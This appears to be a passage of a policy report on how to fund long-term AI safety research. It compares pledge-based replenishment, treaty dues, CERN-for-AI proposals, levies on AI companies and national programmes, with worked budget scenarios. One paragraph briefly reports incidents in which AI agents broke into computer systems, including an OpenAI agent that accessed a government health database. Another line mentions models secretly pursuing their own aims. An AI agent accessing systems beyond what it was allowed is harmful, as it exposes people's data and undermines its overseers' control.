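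These questions come back with every new model, and some are already old. Researchers described the problem of overseeing AI training with limited human effort, known as scalable oversight, in 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using the methods proposed for it in production. If a funder had chosen this problem in 2016, the question would still be relevant today, though ten years of funding might not have solved it.

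The best timing for funding depends largely on when AI systems can do reliable research on questions that people can't easily check. If that happens within a few years, money spent on human researchers now may be worth much more than money promised for 2034. If it doesn't, the field will need experienced people for a long time. A funder unsure which will happen could make long commitments to people and institutions but short ones to particular methods, much as HHMI does.

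Regular reviews fit this arrangement if a lack of early results doesn't automatically end the funding. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments in the study at the first review and 28.3% at the second. Past achievements affected the outcome of the second review but had no clear effect on the first. Reviewers can also be wrong about which ideas are promising. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop his work on gene targeting. He continued anyway, had good evidence within four years that it could work, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the research.

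### What a financing system should provide

Relying on a single funder is risky, even if it is a rich government. In 2025 the Trump administration's cuts froze or shrank research at many federal science agencies, according to *Costs of Cutting Funding Scientific Research* (2025), a brief from IMPA, a policy institute at American University. A programme that gets 40% of its money from one funder and promises its staff two years' notice needs a reserve worth 80% of its yearly budget to cover the loss if that funder suddenly withdraws.

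The evidence points to four requirements, although the exact numbers are a matter of judgement:

- Funders should commit for at least five years at a time and be able to renew for another five. Reviews along the way can change the projects without ending support for the team.
- Researchers should get two years' notice before a programme ends or makes a large cut, and no gap between grants should last more than 30 days.
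- The system should be able to pay for urgent evaluations or computing within six months, but it should increase the number of long-term research posts more gradually.
- The programme should be able to lose its largest payer without breaking its promises to staff, and no AI company should be able to stop an evaluation of its own models by withdrawing money.

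## Whether replenishment could carry AI safety research

A research team that needs ten years of funding might prefer compulsory dues to pledges, because members owe dues every year whether or not they feel generous. The argument for paying for AI safety research this way has four premises:

1. Long-horizon AI safety research needs funding that stays steady beyond one replenishment cycle.
2. Replenishment doesn't provide steady funding.
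3. Assessed contributions do.
4. Enough governments would agree to pay them.

Anyone who accepts all four should want an organisation that funds the research by charging its members dues. There is fairly good evidence that the research needs steady funding, but only poor evidence that governments would agree to pay dues. Whether dues are steadier than pledges depends largely on how one government behaves.

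### Whether the research needs steady funding

The studies of American biologists support this premise for theory and ambitious interpretability work, where results can take longer than one cycle and a team can lose its junior staff if a payment is late. The premise is weaker for computing credits, which a fund can buy whenever it has the money.

The main objection is that ten years may be far too long. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears of recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. Some people expect it as soon as the summer of 2027. If they're right, human researchers in a programme that starts in 2027 might do most of their useful work in its first year.

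A funder can't know whether predictions of very short timelines are right. If it gives even odds to human researchers staying useful for two years or for ten, it should expect six useful years on average, twice the length of a Global Fund cycle. A belief in very short timelines is a better argument against treaty dues than against steady funding, because the first payment under a new treaty might not arrive until the research had stopped mattering.

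### Whether replenishment is too unsteady

Pledges to the Global Fund barely changed between 2010 and 2022 after adjusting for inflation, so a research programme whose budget followed them would have had twelve years of stable funding from 2010. A programme that started in 2020 would have faced a 28% real fall in pledges halfway through. Nobody could have predicted at the start which programme would have stable funding, so the premise is right about replenishment on its own.

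A fund can add protection against a poor replenishment round. Its donors could sign long contracts like IFFIm's without borrowing against them, or fill a reserve in a good round. Lost income is also easier to replace in a small programme. The Global Fund's pledges fell by about US$1.07 billion a year in 2025, more than any single donor could easily replace. If a programme of US$100 million a year lost a fifth of its income, one large foundation could provide the missing US$20 million a year. But a programme of that size might have only five or six serious donors, so each donor's decision would matter more.

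### Whether dues are steadier

Most governments pay their dues. UN members other than the United States have paid at least 97% of their regular dues for 2025 and 2026, and industrialised countries have paid the Multilateral Fund well over 90% of what they agreed to pay. The United States has paid the UN about 56% of its share for the same two years, and it left WHO without paying what it owed. Dues are therefore much steadier when an organisation's largest member wants it to exist.

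An organisation could limit the damage by lowering the maximum share. On the current UN scale, the United States owes 22% and China 20%. If the maximum were 10%, a refusal by either would cost the organisation 10% of its budget. But the other members would pay 80% of the total instead of 58%, so their bills would rise by about 38%. Germany's share of a US$100 million budget would go from US$5.7 million to US$7.9 million. That seems affordable, though German taxpayers might object to paying more so that the two countries with the biggest AI industries could pay less.

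### Whether governments would agree to pay

Governments have so far asked for voluntary money. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" to help countries develop AI skills and infrastructure, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page on the Compact's implementation. The UN is also abolishing posts, so its members are unlikely to add a research programme to its regular budget.

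The American position is a bigger obstacle. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The administration, which has also announced US withdrawal from 66 international bodies, won't readily sign a treaty that requires it to pay for AI research.

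Supporters of dues can point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve governments signed its convention in July 1953, which took effect in September 1954. Members pay according to their national income and together contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The United States has never been a member, though it has paid for equipment and its physicists work there. CERN shows that governments can agree fairly quickly to pay dues for open-ended research, even without the richest country joining.

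The comparison between CERN and AI is imperfect. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that building CERN's accelerators and detectors required governments to pool money and expertise. Alignment theorists mostly need salaries, which any rich country can afford on its own, and the most capable AI models belong to companies.

Governments could also avoid a new treaty by collecting dues through an organisation they already belong to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, lets groups of members share the cost of a programme by formula without billing the rest. Its staff mainly study policy, so they would have to learn to run a large science grant programme. Even so, this looks more realistic than a treaty open to every country.

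### The case for replenishment

Replenishment can start with whichever donors are ready. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, called for a global health fund in April 2001, and the Global Fund approved its first grants a year later. Reluctant governments could not block the fund, because it did not need a treaty that parliaments had to ratify. This speed may be the best argument for paying for AI safety research with voluntary contributions, since a year's delay might be very harmful.

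A voluntary fund can also accept money from anyone, whereas dues come from governments. The Gates Foundation alone promised the Global Fund US$912 million in its latest round. Non-government donors matter even more in AI, because companies have the models and computing power that researchers need. Several companies already contribute to the Alignment Project, though an independent fund would have to stop them from influencing evaluations of their own products.

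Replenishment funding can grow fast. The Global Fund's yearly pledges rose by 75% between its first and second replenishments. By contrast, WHO's membership dues took fourteen years to rise by 3%, because every member had to agree to the increase.

Scale is perhaps the most persuasive argument for replenishment. Even after the worst fall in its history, the Global Fund's latest round raised US$12.64 billion, about 350 times the Alignment Project's total. A safety programme of US$100 million a year would equal only 2.4% of the Global Fund's annual pledges. If that programme lost a fifth of its pledges, it would still be far larger than most of today's safety grant programmes, so its supporters might sensibly accept some instability.

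Donors' willingness to give these totals for health, after more than twenty years of campaigning, doesn't show that they would pay for AI safety, especially when most of them are cutting aid. But governments don't have to fund AI safety research from aid budgets. The British government pays for its AI Security Institute through its science and technology department, and defence ministries have their own reasons to care about AI that people can't control.

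### Results that donors can count

Health funds can tell donors how many lives their money would help to save. In its latest investment case, the Global Fund said that US$18 billion would help to save 23 million lives, or less than US$800 a life. The true cost is higher because countries' own health spending would pay for part of that result, but a minister can still explain the figure to voters in one sentence.

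Modellers estimate the lives saved by working out how many people would have died without the programmes and subtracting the number who did die. They can do this because they know roughly how deadly untreated HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are. Researchers have no such baseline for disasters caused by advanced AI. If ten years pass without one, it would be hard to tell whether the research prevented a disaster or whether one was never likely.

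The Global Fund also uses targets to decide what to pay its recipients. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) recommends doing the same for projects that help countries use AI. A fund for these projects can check whether a country has trained its officials or opened a computing centre. In safety research, paying by targets would favour problems that already have good tests over harder questions, such as whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. AI agents can now work cheaply on some of the problems that have good tests.

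CEPI, which pays for research on vaccines against epidemic diseases, is the closest comparison for judging whether a replenishment needs countable results to succeed. It asked donors for US$3.5 billion and had raised about US$1.5 billion, or 43% of its target, by the end of its summit in March 2022. This poor result is only weak evidence that donors avoid research, because the summit took place two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and CEPI had offered donors a clear goal of developing vaccines within 100 days.

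The Global Fund had good results to show in 2025, but France still cut its pledge by 59% while praising the fund's work. Measurable results probably help a fund attract donors, but they don't stop a government with a large deficit from giving less.

Fear of AI incidents, rather than lives saved, could motivate donors to pledge. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Security Council's meeting followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, and that on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. A pledging summit held that week might have done well. But money that follows incidents would arrive in bursts. If the research worked and three years passed without incidents, donors might decide they could stop paying for it.

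### International proposals and the money behind them

Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (Reddel and Pataki, 2024) reports that in July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources as CERN does. Reddel and Pataki work at a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, which has drawn up a much more detailed plan.

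*CERN for AI*, a report by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes an institution whose core mission is trustworthy AI and asks for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. At November 2025 exchange rates, that is about three times what the Global Fund raised in its latest round. Much of the money would buy enough computing power to compete with leading companies, so only part of the spending would count as safety research.

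The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* recommends setting up a CERN for AI as a Joint Undertaking, a partnership under EU law. The first members would be countries in the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. In existing partnerships of this kind, the EU budget and the participating governments usually share the cost. EU members already make compulsory payments to the EU, and its long-term budget lasts seven years, so a European programme could be funded for longer periods than Gavi without a new treaty.

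The EU has not come close to funding this plan. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed, and that CERN succeeded by bringing people, money and equipment together in one place. The Commission has announced a Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI. But the Commission's strategy is about using AI in science, and using AI to design proteins, for example, is not safety research.

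The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI has copied most from global health. The Secretary-General's report suggested that it start with US$1 billion to US$3 billion, spent over two to four years. Voluntary contributions from governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The report also suggested bonds like IFFIm's, debt relief in return for spending on AI, and having technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. At those rates, raising US$3 billion would take US$6 trillion to US$30 trillion in transactions.

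This fund would help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills, and develop national AI strategies. Some of that would make AI safer, for example by teaching officials how to regulate it, but the fund would not pay for long-horizon safety research. It would also close once it had met its goals.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has struggled to get a global AI fund established. In February 2026 he set a target of US$3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). In September a news report still described the fund as something he had called for (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future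 of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is stepping down after ten years in office, so the fund may depend on whether his successor wants it.

A more modest network of national AI safety institutes already exists. Nine governments and the European Union launched it in November 2024 to share methods for testing models. At the launch, governments and foundations announced more than US$11 million for research on AI-generated content. However, the network has no common budget, and each member pays for its own institute.

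| Initiative | Sum | Purpose | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Developing trustworthy AI | Probably the EU and participating governments | Proposal |
| UN Global Fund for AI | US$1–3 billion over two to four years | AI capacity in poorer countries | Mainly governments and foundations, voluntarily | Proposal |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No common budget | Methods for testing models | Each member pays for its own institute | Operating |
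| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Safety research | The UK government and its partners | Money committed |

The only money in this table committed to safety research is also the smallest amount. Larger announcements deserve some suspicion, as the Secretary-General's report warns that several recent announcements did not clearly identify a source of funding. The report also mentions a planned US$60 billion fund for AI in Africa and a €200 billion EU investment programme, but neither is mainly about safety.

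### A ten-year programme at US$100 million a year

Suppose a programme wants to spend US$100 million a year for ten years. The example below ignores inflation and assumes that money arrives evenly. It uses three designs:

- **Replenishment.** Donors announce US$100 million a year for the first five years and a fifth less for the next five. They pay 75% of both pledges.
- **Dues.** Members owe US$100 million a year. One member that owes 22% pays nothing, and the others pay in full.
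- **A mixture.** Dues are meant to provide US$50 million a year and pledges the other US$50 million, with the same losses as above. Donors also supply a reserve of US$100 million at the start, which the programme uses only to keep spending level after the first five years.

| Design | Spending in each of years 1–5 (US$ million) | Spending in each of years 6–10 (US$ million) | Total spent (US$ million) |
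|---|---|---|---|
| Replenishment | 75 | 60 | 675 |
| Dues | 78 | 78 | 780 |
| Mixture with a reserve | 76.5 | 76.5 | 765, with 62.5 left in reserve |

The 75% payment rate has the largest effect on the replenishment total. Over ten years, the programme's spending falls US$325 million short of its US$1 billion target, US$225 million because of unpaid pledges and US$100 million because the second round is smaller. But the 75% rate comes from the Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment, whose announced total included US$1.07 billion that the United States had offered on a condition other donors never met. Excluding that money, the rate was 80%. At that rate, the programme would spend US$80 million a year in the first round and US$64 million a year in the second, or US$720 million in all.

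Managers can also plan for unpaid pledges. If they expect to receive 75% of what donors pledge, they can hire for US$75 million from the start or seek US$133 million in pledges to receive about US$100 million. The fall in funding between rounds does more damage to the research than unpaid pledges do. If each post costs US$300,000 a year, cutting annual spending by US$15 million means losing 50 posts.

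The result under dues depends on how much the largest member withholds and when it starts withholding. If it pays nothing from the first year, the programme is smaller than planned but its spending is steady. If it pays for five years and then stops, spending falls from US$100 million to US$78 million, a slightly steeper drop than in the replenishment example. If it pays 56% of its share, roughly as the United States has done at the UN, the programme has about US$90 million a year.

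The example also assumes that dues begin at once. Each year spent negotiating a treaty would reduce the programme's spending by US$78 million, so a 16-month delay would eliminate the advantage of dues over replenishment. With a three-year delay, the programme would spend only US$546 million in the ten years.

The reserve keeps spending steady in the mixture. Income falls from US$76.5 million a year to US$69 million, and the reserve fills the gap. But donors would have to provide the reserve's US$100 million in addition to everything else. If they gave the same reserve to a programme funded entirely by replenishment, it could spend US$75 million every year and finish with US$25 million left, which would achieve nearly all the benefit without any dues.

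The case for a core of dues is stronger if replenishment could collapse completely. If the second round raised nothing, the mixed programme would still collect US$39 million a year in dues, and it could spend US$59 million a year by using its whole reserve. A programme that relied only on replenishment could spend just US$20 million a year, all from its reserve. A core of dues therefore protects a programme against such a collapse, but a reserve is a simpler way to handle the kind of fall that the Global Fund has experienced.

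### Who would pay

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. On the UN scale, these two countries would owe 42% of the programme's dues. If the United States left and the other countries agreed to make up the difference, each of their bills would rise by 28%. If China left too, the increase would be 72%.

A smaller group that included the United States would depend on that country even more. If the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and India split the bill using the UN scale, the United States would pay half. Replenishment doesn't avoid this dependence, since the United States pledged 38% of the money announced for the Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment.

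A group without either country could still afford the programme. If Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France divided US$100 million a year according to their UN shares, Japan would pay about US$34 million, Germany US$28 million, and the United Kingdom and France US$19 million each. The British share would be a little over a fifth of the AI Security Institute's annual spending. But if any of the four left, the programme would lose at least 19% of its income.

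If the United States left, the fund would lose American money and might also lose the cooperation of American companies, which a hostile administration could discourage. The fund could still pay theorists in Oxford or Toronto, but evaluators often need a company's cooperation to test a model before release. Under either system, the programme would need a working relationship with the companies even if their governments paid nothing.

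The United States still joins international groups on AI when it supports their purpose. In November 2026, it and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories agreed to set up working groups, including one on security. The declaration suggests that the United States would be more likely to support a voluntary group of allies than a UN body with dues, though it has nothing to do with funding safety research.

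### Charging AI companies

A government could instead charge the companies that create the risk. New York has passed such a levy, though it will fund oversight rather than research. From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers of the most advanced models to pay a share of the running costs of a new oversight office, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It applies to developers with at least US$500 million in revenue the previous year. The state can fine those that fail to file a required disclosure and recover any unpaid charges.

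That gives New York more power over a company than the UN has over a government. The levy still depends on politics. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT names New York's as a likely target.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), so a levy on profits would collect nothing from them. The paper's options include taxes on revenue, chips and tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process). A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise US$100 million from every US$100 billion of sales. At that rate, a company just large enough to fall under New York's law would pay US$500,000.

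Safety researchers would have to compete for the money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would spend the tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Bernie Sanders wants leading AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund worth about US$7 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The fund would pay 5% a year, or US$350 billion, directly to Americans. The research programme would need less than 0.03% of that payout, but legislators can find more popular uses for the money.

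A much smaller gift of shares could create the US$2.5 billion endowment needed to pay out US$100 million a year at a real return of 4%. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of US$1.3 trillion, so a stake of about 0.2% would have been enough. The programme would have to sell the shares soon after receiving them, because otherwise its income would depend on the success of a company whose models it might have to criticise.

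Independence is the main concern with any company money. Under a bill Anthropic has proposed to Congress, evaluators whose salaries AI companies might pay would help decide whether the government could halt an AI model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. A compulsory levy reduces the problem if a public agency collects the money and chooses the researchers, because no company can punish a bad result by refusing to pay. Companies could still lobby to lower the levy, and they would find it easy to organise because only a handful would be paying it.

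### Separate national programmes

Each government could also keep its money and run its own programme. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is £66 million (about US$88 million), so one country already spends almost as much as the programme in the example, and it needed no treaty or summit to do so. National programmes can also test models that raise security concerns, which a government might not want to share with a large group of members.

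Separate funders may protect researchers better than one pooled fund. American labs with several major grants lost no staff when one payment came late. If a team had grants from agencies in London, Ottawa and Canberra, it could survive a budget cut at any one of them. A single international fund might spread its own risk across many donors but still leave each team with only one source of income.

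However, several agencies may fund the same popular work while none funds an obscure line of theory. A national institute also answers to a government that may want the country's AI companies to succeed. Most national budgets need parliament's approval every year, so a change of government can end a programme faster than it could end a five-year international pledge.

Governments can solve some of this without pooling their money. The Secretary-General's report proposes a platform where funders would share their upcoming commitments every quarter and look for gaps and duplication, while each kept control of its own budget. National agencies that fund AI safety could do the same. They could also agree to give one another two years' notice before a large cut, so the others had time to take over the projects worth keeping.
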